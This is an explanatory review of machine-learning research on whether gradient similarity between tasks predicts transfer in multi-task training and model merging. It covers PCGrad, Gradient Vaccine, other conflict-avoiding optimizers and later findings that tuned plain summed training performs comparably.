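# Gradient similarity between tasks as a predictor of success in multi-task learning and model merging

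## Background: shared weights, task gradients and merged models

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

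Multi-task learning and model merging are two common ways to get one network that performs several tasks. Multi-task learning trains a single network on all the tasks together, while model merging trains a separate copy for each task and then combines the copies' weights by arithmetic. Both methods use one set of weights for every task, and some combinations of tasks work well while others work badly. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since twenty tasks make 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. Researchers are therefore interested in using gradient similarity, a general term for any measure of how alike two tasks' gradients are, to predict with little compute which combinations will work.

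### One network, several tasks

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) describes the usual multi-task design as an encoder whose weights all the tasks share, with a small output layer, or head, for each task. The encoder turns the input into an internal representation, and each head turns it into an answer for its task. For example, a network for street scenes might have one head that assigns every pixel to a class and another that estimates how far away each pixel is.

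Each task has its own loss, and joint training minimizes a weighted sum of these losses, most often with equal weights. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), calls this procedure by its standard name, linear scalarization. Tasks can be loosely defined. The survey's examples include a language model that developers want to be good at reasoning and coding while also being safe and fair.

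A task gradient is the gradient of one task's loss with respect to the shared weights only. It excludes the task-specific heads because task A's head has no effect on task B's loss. When a model is trained on a weighted sum of the task losses, the gradient for the shared weights is the same weighted sum of the task gradients, and each step of plain gradient descent moves the shared weights in the opposite direction.

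One reason to train jointly is that a single network takes less computation to run than several. The other is the hope that training on data for one task will help the network perform another. But Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) begin *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* by observing that joint training often gives worse overall performance, because the tasks' objectives can compete. Transfer is the change in a task's performance on held-out data (data not used in training) when the network learns the task alongside others instead of alone. Transfer is positive if performance improves and negative if it worsens.

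Mueller and colleagues built a small test case where the answer is known beforehand. They split FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, into two halves of 25,000 images and treated each half as a task. Training on both halves together produced positive transfer to the first, as expected, because the second half was effectively more data of the same kind. When they randomly permuted the second half's labels, the transfer to the first half became negative.

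Transfer concerns performance on held-out data, whereas a task gradient describes the loss on the data used to compute it, normally training data. Predicting transfer from gradients therefore requires extrapolating both from one step to a whole training run and from training loss to performance on new data.

### What a step on one task does to another

Call the shared weights w. Write A(w) and B(w) for the losses of two tasks at those weights, and a and b for their gradients there. Now take one step on task B alone, with step size t, so that the weights move from w to w − t·b. For a small enough move, any loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Task A's gradient is a and the move is −t·b, which gives

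A(w − t·b) = A(w) − t·(a · b) + terms of order t²

A step of size t along task B's negative gradient changes task A's loss by about −t times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. Training on B therefore also lowers A's loss when the dot product is positive, and raises it when the dot product is negative. Nearly every argument for gradient similarity as a predictor starts from this approximation. *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing training data for language models, derives it in this form, and *Stiffness* (2019) had already used it for pairs of training examples instead of pairs of tasks.

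*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one weight. Let A(w) = (w − 10)² and B(w) = w², so that A's loss is lowest at w = 10 and B's at w = 0. The gradients are 2(w − 10) and 2w. At w = −20 they are −60 and −40, so both tasks need a larger w and a step on B helps A. At w = 5 they are −10 and +10. A step on B with t = 0.01 takes w from 5 to 4.9 and raises A's loss from 25 to 26.01, a rise of 1.01. The formula predicts a rise of 1.

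The missing 0.01 is the t² term, which depends on how sharply A's loss curves along the direction of the step. It is small here but grows with the square of t. With t = 1, a step on B moves w from −20 to 20, and A's loss falls by 800 instead of the 2,400 the formula predicted.

The example also shows that whether two tasks agree depends on the weights. These two agree at weights below 0 and above 10 and disagree at weights in between. Du and colleagues warn that gradient similarity is a local quantity, so a negative value at one step does not guarantee that training with the second task will slow the first overall.

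Joint training steps on both tasks at once, so with equal coefficients the move is −t·(a + b), and A's loss changes by about −t·(a · a + a · b). The first term comes from A's own gradient and always lowers A's loss. A negative a · b slows A's progress compared with the same step taken on A alone, but A's loss rises only if a · b is larger in magnitude than a · a, which requires b to be longer than a.

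One can also directly measure how a training step on task B affects task A by comparing A's loss before and after the step. Task affinity is the measured or estimated effect that training on one task has on another task's loss.

### Cosine, dot product and distance

Three measures do most of the work in this literature.

- The dot product, a · b, is what the expansion calls for. It depends on the directions of the gradients and on their lengths.
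- The gradient cosine divides the dot product by both lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). Lengths have no influence on it, and *GRACE* prefers it for that reason.
- The gradient distance is the Euclidean, or L2, length of a − b. Its square equals |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b), so the lengths come in twice: once on their own and once through the dot product.

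Two-entry vectors are enough to show how far these can come apart.

| a | b | Cosine | Dot product | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 24 | 1.41 |
| (3, 4) | (8, 6) | 0.96 | 48 | 5.39 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| (0.03, 0.04) | (−0.03, −0.04) | −1 | −0.0025 | 0.10 |

Doubling the second gradient nearly quadruples the distance but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Shrinking both gradients tenfold cuts the distance tenfold and also leaves the cosine unchanged. The two gradients in the last row point in exactly opposite directions, but their distance is the smallest in the table because both are tiny. A finding about gradient distance may therefore mostly reflect gradient length, and it needs a separate check before it can be applied to the cosine.

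*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines gradient conflict as a negative cosine between task gradients and introduces PCGrad, a training method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Some conflict is unavoidable late in training. At an exact minimum of the sum of two losses, the two task gradients add up to zero, so their cosine is −1 unless both gradients are zero, however compatible the tasks are otherwise. In the example above, this minimum is at w = 5.

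A measured gradient also depends on the examples used to compute it. Training normally estimates gradients from small random batches, and Du and colleagues found it hard to estimate the cosine between task gradients accurately from such batches. They used only the sign of the cosine in most of their experiments.

### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning takes a base model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, and trains it further on one task. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that two networks that start from different random weights can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and that merging them by averaging their weights then destroys what they learned. Copies fine-tuned from one base model mostly keep its order of units, which makes arithmetic on their weights meaningful.

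Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied the vocabulary. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors back to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector A + task vector B)

Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient λ on held-out validation data. Weight averaging, the older and simpler method, takes the mean of the fine-tuned weights. For two models, this is the same formula with λ fixed at one half. Ilharco and colleagues avoided the question of separate heads by using models that need none, such as CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it against written labels. For other models, they suggested merging only the shared weights.

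More recent methods try to stop the task vectors from spoiling one another:

- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, resets the smallest changes to zero, picks for each weight the sign with the larger total magnitude, and averages only the changes that have that sign.
- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), after which any merging method can combine them.
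- Task singular vector merging breaks each layer's change into its main directions and makes overlapping directions from different tasks orthogonal (at right angles) before adding them up.

Merged models usually lose some accuracy, and tasks differ in difficulty, so researchers report normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the two ratios for a pair of tasks. Ilharco and colleagues got 98.9 percent on average when they added task vectors in pairs, and 91.2 percent with the best model that combined all eight of their image tasks. Even without fine-tuning or merging, the smallest CLIP model they used would have a normalized accuracy of around a half, since it scored 48.3 percent on the same eight tasks before fine-tuning and 90.2 percent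 after.

Yadav and colleagues compared joint training and merging on the same small CLIP-type image model. Separately fine-tuned copies averaged 90.5 percent accuracy, and a jointly trained network averaged 88.9. With validation data for tuning, task arithmetic reached 70.1 and TIES 73.6, while plain averaging reached 65.8. The gap was smaller with a larger model, where joint training reached 93.5 and TIES 86.0. Merging many tasks loses far more accuracy than training on them together, so there is a large loss to predict.

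Researchers testing such forecasts mostly report the Pearson correlation, r. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities, such as the gradient distance and normalized accuracy of many model pairs, follow a straight line. The square of r is the share of variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains, so an r of 0.5 means 25 percent and an r of 0.3 means 9 percent.

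### The same weights or different ones

In joint training, both task gradients are computed at the same weights of a single network. The first-order expansion requires this, because a and b must both be computed at w. Separately fine-tuned models have different weights, so task A's gradient at model A and task B's gradient at model B are the slopes of two losses at two different points. Their dot product does not give the effect of any step from either point. If fine-tuning has gone well, both gradients are also close to zero on the training data, so their remaining direction may be largely noise.

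In the one-weight example, averaging fully fine-tuned copies gives the same merged model whether the task gradients at the base model agree or conflict. At a base model of w = −20, the two gradients have a cosine of 1. Fine-tuning to the end on each task produces copies at w = 10 and w = 0, where each copy's gradient on its own task is zero and the cosine between these gradients is undefined. The average of the copies is w = 5, with a loss of 25 on each task. At a base model of w = 5, the cosine is −1, but fine-tuning produces the same two copies and therefore the same average. Under task arithmetic with λ = 1, the base model with agreeing gradients gives a worse result, because adding its two task vectors (+30 and +20) overshoots to w = 30.

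This problem is less severe in real networks, because they have a vast number of good solutions and fine-tuning tends to settle on one near the base model. The starting point therefore does influence where the copies end up. Model merging is also directly linked to the gradients used in multi-task learning. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out that after a single full-batch step of gradient descent, a task vector is exactly the negative task gradient at the base model times the step size. With longer fine-tuning, this equality no longer holds exactly.

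In model merging, "gradient similarity" can therefore refer to different measurements. One can compare two tasks' gradients at the base model, where the expansion holds for the first steps of fine-tuning. One can also compare them at the two fine-tuned models, as Zhou and colleagues do, using a pass through each model on a small calibration set. Or one can measure how much a single task's gradient differs between the fine-tuned model's weights and those of a jointly trained model. This last quantity is called gradient mismatch. It differs from gradient conflict, which compares the gradients of two losses at the same weights.

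## The view that conflicting gradients make tasks hurt each other

The first-order expansion describes how one small step on a task changes another task's loss. It suggests that these changes add up over a training run, causing positive transfer between tasks with similar gradients and negative transfer between tasks with conflicting gradients. If this is right, a developer can treat a negative cosine between two gradients as a warning and drop or edit one of them during training.

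Much of the evidence for this view comes from training methods that do one or the other. The usual baseline is linear scalarization, which trains on a sum of the task losses with fixed weights.

### Leaving out a gradient that disagrees

Du and colleagues considered adding an auxiliary task solely to improve learning on a main task. In their one-weight example, with a main loss of (w − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of w², the auxiliary task helps at some values of w and hurts at others. They therefore proposed computing the cosine between the two task gradients on the shared weights at each step. If the cosine is zero or positive, the sum of both gradients updates the shared weights. If it is negative, only the main gradient does.

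Starting at w = −20 with small steps, both gradients push w up to 0. The rule then drops the auxiliary task, and w continues to 10, where the main loss is zero. Adding the two gradients throughout would instead bring w to 5, where the main loss is 25.

Du and colleagues proved that with small enough steps the rule always takes the main task to a point where its gradient is zero. The dot product of the update with the main gradient is the squared length of the main gradient plus a term that the rule keeps non-negative, so each small step lowers the main loss. The proof does not limit how long this takes. They constructed a main loss with a flat region into which the auxiliary gradient pushes the weights. Every step still lowered the main loss, but training took longer than without the auxiliary task.

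They then tested the rule on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The main task was to tell images of class A from a background of 998 other classes, and the auxiliary task was the same for class B. They chose three near pairs, such as Siberian husky and malamute, that were close in both ImageNet's tree of labels and the internal representation of a pretrained network. They also chose three far pairs, such as traffic light and rock python. During joint training, the cosine between the task gradients on the shared layers was higher for the near pairs and mostly negative for the far ones.

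For the far pairs, joint training gave lower test accuracy on the main task than training on it alone. The rule started to block the auxiliary task only at around step 15,000, but it eventually recovered the single-task accuracy. For the near pairs, the auxiliary task sped up early training, but all methods ended with similar accuracy. Among these six pairs, chosen to be very close or very far apart, the cosine therefore separated harmful partners from harmless ones but did not identify a partner that improved the final result.

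A second test used handwritten digits as the main task and the same digits, rotated, as the auxiliary task. Here the rule prevented only some of the harm:

| Rotation | Error, main task alone | Error, joint training | Error, cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |

These are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points. The rule removed about a third of the damage at 135 degrees.

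The largest gains came in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Du and colleagues trained a teacher in small grid worlds, removed the most valuable rewards, and had a new agent learn in the altered worlds with the teacher's advice as an auxiliary task, so the advice was good in some places and bad in others. Over 1,000 worlds, the agent averaged about 3 points with the cosine rule, compared with about 1 point either without the teacher or with its advice always added. But with a teacher whose advice was right everywhere, the rule did worse than always adding the advice, because the gradient estimates were so noisy that the rule often discarded good advice.

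Du and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides noise. A cosine of 1 does not guarantee that the auxiliary task helps. If the two gradients are aligned, adding the second only lengthens the step, which a higher learning rate (the step size) would also do. They expect most of the benefit to come from gradients that agree only partly, because the network then learns something from the auxiliary task that it does not yet learn from the main one. They also assume that a step which raises the main loss now will slow learning overall, although such a step can move the network out of a poor region and towards a better solution. They report not seeing this in practice.

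### Three conditions that make conflict harmful

Yu and colleagues studied the harder problem in which training cannot ignore any of the tasks. They state that "conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own". A small enough step against the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss, whatever the angle between the tasks' gradients, so if one task's loss rises, the other's falls by more.

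They proposed that conflict does damage when it coincides with two other conditions, and called the combination the "tragic triad":

- The gradients conflict.
- One gradient is much longer than the other. The long one then dominates the sum, and the step serves its task at the other's expense.
- The summed loss curves sharply upward along the step. The gradient then overestimates how much the dominating task will gain and underestimates how much the other will lose.

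This can be pictured as a steep, narrow valley. One task's gradient is very long and points almost straight across the valley, while the other task improves along the valley floor. Training bounces between the walls and hardly moves along the floor. Yu and colleagues built an example with two valley-shaped losses and two weights, and found that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, stalled at a point where all three conditions held. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, modified the example and tried five starting points. Adam on the average loss got stuck from two of them, while three methods that edit the gradients got stuck from none.

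### How PCGrad edits the gradients

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", tries to break the triad by removing the conflict. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute every task's gradient on the current batch of examples.
2. Take one task's gradient, a, and go through the other tasks in random order. Wherever a has a negative cosine with another task's gradient, b, replace a with a − (a · b / |b|²) b. This subtracts the part of a that points against b and leaves a vector at right angles to b.
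3. Do the same for every other task, always comparing with the original gradients.
4. Add up the edited gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer in place of the ordinary one.

Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

Take a = (1, 0) for task 1 and b = (−3, 1) for task 2. Their dot product is −3 and their cosine is about −0.95, and b is about three times as long as a. The plain sum is (−2, 1). PCGrad changes a to (0.1, 0.3) and b to (0, 1), which add up to (0.1, 1.3). To first order, a step of size t changes the losses like this:

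| Update | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−2, 1) | +2t | −7t | −5t |
| PCGrad, (0.1, 1.3) | −0.1t | −t | −1.1t |

PCGrad protects task 1, whose loss rises when the gradients are simply summed. But it lowers the summed loss, which training is supposed to minimize, by only 1.1t, compared with 5t for the plain sum. If PCGrad does better on the summed loss in a case like this, the gain must come from curvature, which the first-order estimate leaves out.

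An identity in the appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper makes it easier to see what the projection does. For two conflicting tasks, the PCGrad update equals

(1 + |cos| × |b|/|a|) × a + (1 + |cos| × |a|/|b|) × b

where |cos| is the size of the cosine. In the example this is 4a + 1.3b. With two tasks, then, PCGrad is a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, and the task with the shorter gradient gets the larger increase. If the gradients have equal lengths, both weights are 1 + |cos|, and PCGrad takes the plain summed step made up to twice as long. A higher learning rate would have the same effect. The projection changes the direction of a two-task update only when the gradients have unequal lengths.

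### What the two theorems cover

Yu and colleagues proved two main results for a pair of tasks. Both use a constant L that limits how sharply the summed loss can curve. Moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient of this loss by at most L times that distance.

By Theorem 1, if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the step size is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients have a cosine of exactly −1. The one-weight example shows the second outcome. Everywhere between w = 0 and w = 10 the two gradients are exactly opposed, so the projection reduces both to zero and training stops. Starting from w = −20 with small steps, PCGrad would stop just past w = 0, where the summed loss is close to 100. Training on the summed loss without projection would continue to w = 5, where the loss is 50. Yu and colleagues argue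 that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. A real network also has far more weights, so two gradients can differ in many more directions.

The proof also guarantees that each PCGrad step taken under conflict lowers the summed loss by at least ½t(1 − cos²)|a + b|². The standard guarantee for plain gradient descent under the same conditions is ½t|a + b|². In the worked example, 1 − cos² is 0.1, so PCGrad's guarantee is a tenth as large.

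Theorem 2 compares a single PCGrad step with a single plain step and no longer requires convexity. It guarantees that PCGrad leaves the summed loss at least as low if three things hold:

- The cosine is at most −2|a||b| / (|a|² + |b|²). This demands strong conflict when the gradients have similar lengths and allows weaker conflict when their lengths differ a lot.
- The curvature along the plain step is at least ℓ, where ℓ is no smaller than ξL and ξ = (1 − cos²)|a − b|² / |a + b|².
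- The step size is at least 2/(ℓ − ξL).

Since ℓ cannot exceed L, the last condition requires a step of at least 2/L. Theorem 1 requires a step of at most 1/L, so the two theorems never apply to the same step. A bound in the proof also shows that the plain step stops lowering the summed loss once its size reaches 2/ℓ, so Theorem 2 compares PCGrad with a plain step that has already overshot.

In the worked example, whether the PCGrad step lowers the loss depends on the shape of the loss. With L and ℓ set to 1, ξ is 0.34 and Theorem 2 requires a step size of at least 3.03. If the summed loss curves equally in every direction, then at t = 3.03 the plain step raises it by 7.8 and the PCGrad step raises it by 4.5. If the loss curves only along the direction of the plain step, the plain step again raises it by 7.8, but the PCGrad step lowers it by 2.2, because most of the PCGrad update runs in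 directions where the loss is flat. In both cases a plain step with t = 1 would have lowered the loss by 2.5.

A smaller learning rate would therefore have been the better remedy here. It is less attractive in a deep network, where the loss may be steep in a few directions and nearly flat in many others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions then makes progress slow in the flat ones. The best theoretical case for PCGrad is that it makes large steps less harmful when the loss has this shape.

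Another theorem in the appendix does cover small steps, but for milder conflict than Theorem 2 requires. In that case, PCGrad can lower the summed loss more than the plain gradient step, even to first order, but only because its update is longer. Among updates of equal length, the plain gradient step lowers the summed loss the most to first order.

### What PCGrad achieved

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on images and on simulated robots. One of the image tests used NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks: assigning each pixel to one of 13 classes, estimating depth, and estimating which way each surface faces. They added PCGrad to a strong multi-task network and got the best result on eight of nine measures. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 17.7 to 20.2 percent, while the average depth error fell only from 0.593 to 0.590. They took the figures for the other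 methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

In the PCGrad experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, each of the 20 broader categories was a separate task. A single network trained with PCGrad reached 71 percent accuracy, against 67.7 for separate networks. A more informative comparison adds PCGrad to a routing network, which learns which of its parts to use for each task. This raised accuracy from 74.7 percent to 77.5.

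The most striking results came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. With PCGrad, one network learned all ten tasks in the MT10 set and about 70 percent of the fifty in MT50. Without it, a single network learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Agents trained separately on each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

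Liu and colleagues later reported lower success rates for PCGrad, averaging 72 percent on MT10 and 50 percent on MT50 over ten runs. The earlier figures may still be correct, because training set-ups differ between papers, but the difference shows how much the results depend on the set-up. PCGrad still beat ordinary joint training, which reached 49 percent on MT10 and 36 percent on MT50 in the same comparison.

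Two further experiments support the idea that the direction of the update matters. When Yu and colleagues kept only PCGrad's change to the update's length, performance on the robot tasks was much worse than with full PCGrad. Keeping only the change of direction hurt performance less. They also compared PCGrad with a method that pushes the cosine between task gradients towards zero throughout training, and PCGrad performed much better. They concluded that training should reduce conflict but keep the agreement between tasks that already help each other.

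"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" reports direct measurements of the three conditions over the first 100 iterations of training on two robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature was positive and rising. Most steps with conflicting gradients also met Theorem 2's condition on the cosine and the gradient lengths, until the agent trained with PCGrad began to solve the second task and the share of such steps fell. This fits the hypothesis, but it is only one pair of tasks, and the fall may be as much a result of learning the second task as a cause of it.

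The results on images fit the hypothesis less well. If PCGrad works by helping training through steep valleys in the loss, the training loss should fall faster with it. On NYUv2, the training loss fell at about the same rate with and without PCGrad, but PCGrad lowered the validation loss on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues interpret this as regularization, meaning that PCGrad helped the network generalize to new data. They suggest that multi-task supervised learning and multi-task reinforcement learning may face different problems.

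All of these experiments test whether editing gradients improves training, not whether gradient similarity predicts which tasks will do well together. Yu and colleagues did not measure, across many task pairs, how the cosine between two tasks' gradients correlates with the tasks' final success. Editing conflicting gradients can improve training even if the amount of conflict is a poor guide to which tasks to combine.

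### Gradient similarity between languages

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, came closer to testing a forecast. They trained one network to translate 25 languages into English and another to translate English into those languages, treating each language pair as a task. Each network had 375 million weights. Every 1,000 training steps, they computed the cosine between the gradients of every two tasks at the jointly trained network's weights, and they averaged these cosines over training. They computed the gradients on evaluation data made up of the same 3,000 sentences in all 25 languages, so differences in meaning could not account for differences in the gradients.

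The cosines closely matched the language family tree. Slavic languages formed a cluster inside a larger European one, and similarity to the Western European languages fell gradually from West Slavic to South Slavic to East Slavic. The same pattern appeared in public translation data with eight languages. Gradients were also less similar for translation out of English, which is known to be the harder direction for joint training, than for translation into English.

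For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues trained a set of networks on two tasks each: translating English to French, and translating English to another language, such as Spanish or Hindi. They kept the data sampling fixed. Networks whose two tasks had more similar gradients, measured by cosine, produced French translations with higher BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with human translations).

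This is the best evidence so far that gradient similarity and transfer go together, because the experiment measures final performance on held-out text. However, it covers only one target task, and the partner tasks differ in more than their gradients. Spanish shares much more vocabulary and grammar with French than Hindi does, so language family alone might have predicted the result just as well. The experiment does not establish what the cosine adds for a developer who already knows how the languages are related.

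A single average also doesn't show how the cosine varies between layers and during training. Between the French and Hindi tasks, the cosine went from positive to negative in the first layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, and from negative to positive in the first layer of the encoder, which reads the source sentence. A network trained with batches a quarter of the size had lower cosines throughout.

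Many language pairs had positive cosines, so PCGrad almost never had anything to do. Wang and colleagues argued that a cosine of 0.2 may be normal for two distant languages but a bad sign for French and Spanish. Their method, which the paper is named after, gives each pair of tasks its own target, namely a moving average of the cosines that the pair has shown so far in each layer. When the current cosine c falls below the target T, the method adds a multiple k of the other task's gradient b to a:

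k = |a| (T√(1 − c²) − c√(1 − T²)) / (|b|√(1 − T²))

The edited gradient then has a cosine of T with b. For two gradients of equal length with c = 0.2 and T = 0.5, k is about 0.37. Setting T to zero gives PCGrad's projection.

On a four-language test, Wang and colleagues got these BLEU scores for translation out of English:

| Training | French | Average of French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish |
|---|---|---|
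| Separate networks | 41.8 | 20.5 |
| Plain joint training | 37.2 | 22.5 |
| PCGrad | 37.7 | 22.7 |
| PCGrad, layer by layer | 38.0 | 22.9 |
| Gradient Vaccine, layer by layer | 39.3 | 23.9 |

Joint training helped Hindi and Turkish, which had little data, and hurt French and Czech, which had plenty. Removing negative cosines between gradients did little to change this. Raising each pair's cosine to its usual level recovered a bit under half of what French had lost. On the 25-language data, this second method improved the average score for translation into English from 26.7 to 27.2.

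This supports the view in a modified form. The cosine that separates help from harm may not be zero, and a value that is low for a particular pair of tasks may matter more than a negative one. But it also weakens the link to the first-order expansion, in which two tasks with a positive dot product already help each other, so there is no reason to edit their gradients.

### Other optimizers that avoid conflict

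Several other methods replace the plain sum with an update that treats the tasks more evenly. The oldest is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted to deep networks. It uses the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. For gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1), this is about (0.06, 0.24), which lowers both losses at the same rate. CAGrad, from Liu and colleagues, searches near the average gradient for the update that maximizes the smallest gain across tasks. A setting c controls how far from the average it can search. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and at very large values of c it approaches MGDA. Nash-MTL, from *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022), treats the tasks as players bargaining over the update and picks the update that maximizes the product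 of their first-order gains.

These methods also differ in where training ends. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any point where no small step would improve every task, and which point they reach depends on the starting weights. Liu and colleagues proved that CAGrad with c below 1 instead converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, as ordinary gradient descent does.

Navon and colleagues compared all of them on NYUv2, MT10, Cityscapes (two tasks on street images) and QM9 (predicting 11 properties of molecules). The first three columns give the average percentage by which each method did worse than separate networks, so lower is better, and a negative figure means that joint training did better. The last column gives the share of robot tasks solved.

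| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | QM9 | MT10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summed training, equal weights | 5.6 | 22.6 | 177.6 | 0.49 |
| Sum of the logarithms of the losses | 4.4 | 14.1 | 77.8 | – |
| MGDA | 1.4 | 44.1 | 120.5 | – |
| PCGrad | 4.0 | 18.3 | 125.7 | 0.72 |
| CAGrad | 0.2 | 11.6 | 112.8 | 0.83 |
| Nash-MTL | −4.0 | 6.8 | 62.0 | 0.91 |

Every conflict-avoiding method beat plain summed training with equal weights, except MGDA on Cityscapes. On MT10, Nash-MTL matched separately trained agents, which solved 90 percent of the tasks. These results are the strongest experimental evidence for the view, but several later studies found that such optimizers did no better than carefully tuned plain summed training.

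The table also gives reason to doubt that these methods work by fixing conflict. Summing the logarithms of the losses makes training insensitive to the scale of each loss, without ever comparing one task's gradient with another's. On QM9 it beat MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad by a wide margin. Nash-MTL is also insensitive to scale. Navon and colleagues note that with two tasks it amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them, so the angle between the tasks doesn't affect the direction of the update. Its large improvement on Cityscapes, which has two tasks, therefore came from balancing the lengths of the gradients.

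## The view that plain summed training is enough

If conflicting gradients harm joint training, removing the conflict should produce better networks. Yu, Liu, Navon and their colleagues all reported that it did. In 2022 two groups repeated such comparisons with carefully tuned plain summed training, and most of the advantage disappeared. They concluded that gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum of the losses is usually enough, and that many of the earlier gains came from weak baselines.

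### Equal weights and ordinary regularization

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task a weight of 1 and compared this baseline with PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods:

- IMTL uses the combination of task gradients that has the same cosine with each of them.
- GradDrop works on one gradient entry at a time. Where tasks disagree about the sign, it randomly drops the contributions of one sign or the other.
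- RLW draws new random task weights at every step and never compares gradients.

Kurin and colleagues put all methods through the same pipeline, tuning settings such as the learning rate and the L2 penalty (a penalty on large weights) on validation data and reporting results on separate test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which makes overfitting easier to miss. In these image tests, only PCGrad used gradients with respect to the shared weights. MGDA, IMTL and GradDrop used gradients with respect to the encoder's output, which usually take less computation.

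There were three image benchmarks. Multi-MNIST involves classifying two overlapping handwritten digits. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of faces, and each of its 40 yes-or-no attributes is a task. Cityscapes combines depth estimation with assigning each pixel to one of seven classes, for which the table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | Multi-MNIST accuracy | CelebA accuracy | Cityscapes overlap | Seconds per pass through CelebA |
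|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 94.76% | 90.90% | 70.12% | about 290 |
| IMTL | 94.87% | 90.93% | 69.67% | about 360 |
| MGDA | 94.78% | 90.22% | 69.99% | about 700 |
| GradDrop | 93.47% | 90.98% | 70.24% | about 300 |
| PCGrad | 94.79% | 90.93% | 70.25% | about 10,150 |
| RLW (better of two versions) | 94.30% | 90.99% | 70.37% | about 300 |

Almost all the differences between methods are within the margin of error. The clear exception is MGDA on CelebA, which did worse than the baseline. Random weights did as well as any other method on CelebA and Cityscapes, which counts against the view that gradient conflict is the problem. PCGrad was 35 times slower than the baseline on CelebA because it needs a separate gradient for each of the 40 tasks.

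For Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each metric, so the comparison can't show whether any single network does well on both tasks.

Kurin and colleagues also returned to Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark on which PCGrad had done well. They stabilized the baseline with standard techniques: a larger store of past experience, an L2 penalty on the network that chooses actions, and rewards rescaled separately for each task. With these changes, equal weights matched the specialized optimizers on the ten-task set. On the fifty-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a run took nine days, compared with 15 hours for equal weights. IMTL crashed in every run. They suspect that the baseline in the original PCGrad paper was low because it lacked reward normalization. Rescaling rewards mainly evens out the lengths of the task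 gradients and doesn't directly change their angles.

### Optimizers as regularizers

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized optimizers, where they help, act as regularizers, meaning that they reduce overfitting. To test this, they retrained on CelebA without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or an L2 penalty. Plain summed training quickly drove every task's training loss towards its lowest possible value and then started to overfit. The specialized optimizers overfitted later, much as plain summed training does with an L2 penalty. Stopping plain summed training earlier gave comparable accuracy. So conflict was not preventing the network from fitting all 40 tasks, and the hard part was generalizing to new faces.

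Part of the explanation is that some methods can stop before they minimize the summed loss. With two tasks, MGDA and PCGrad can stop where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and Kurin and colleagues proved that IMTL can too. This has much the same effect as early stopping. On CelebA, MGDA and IMTL ended with higher training losses and larger summed gradients than plain summed training.

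Kurin and colleagues proved that when there are more than two tasks, PCGrad still uses a weighted sum of the task gradients, but its changing weights also depend on the random order of the projections. This randomness makes PCGrad resemble RLW, and researchers often credit such noise with steering training towards solutions that generalize better.

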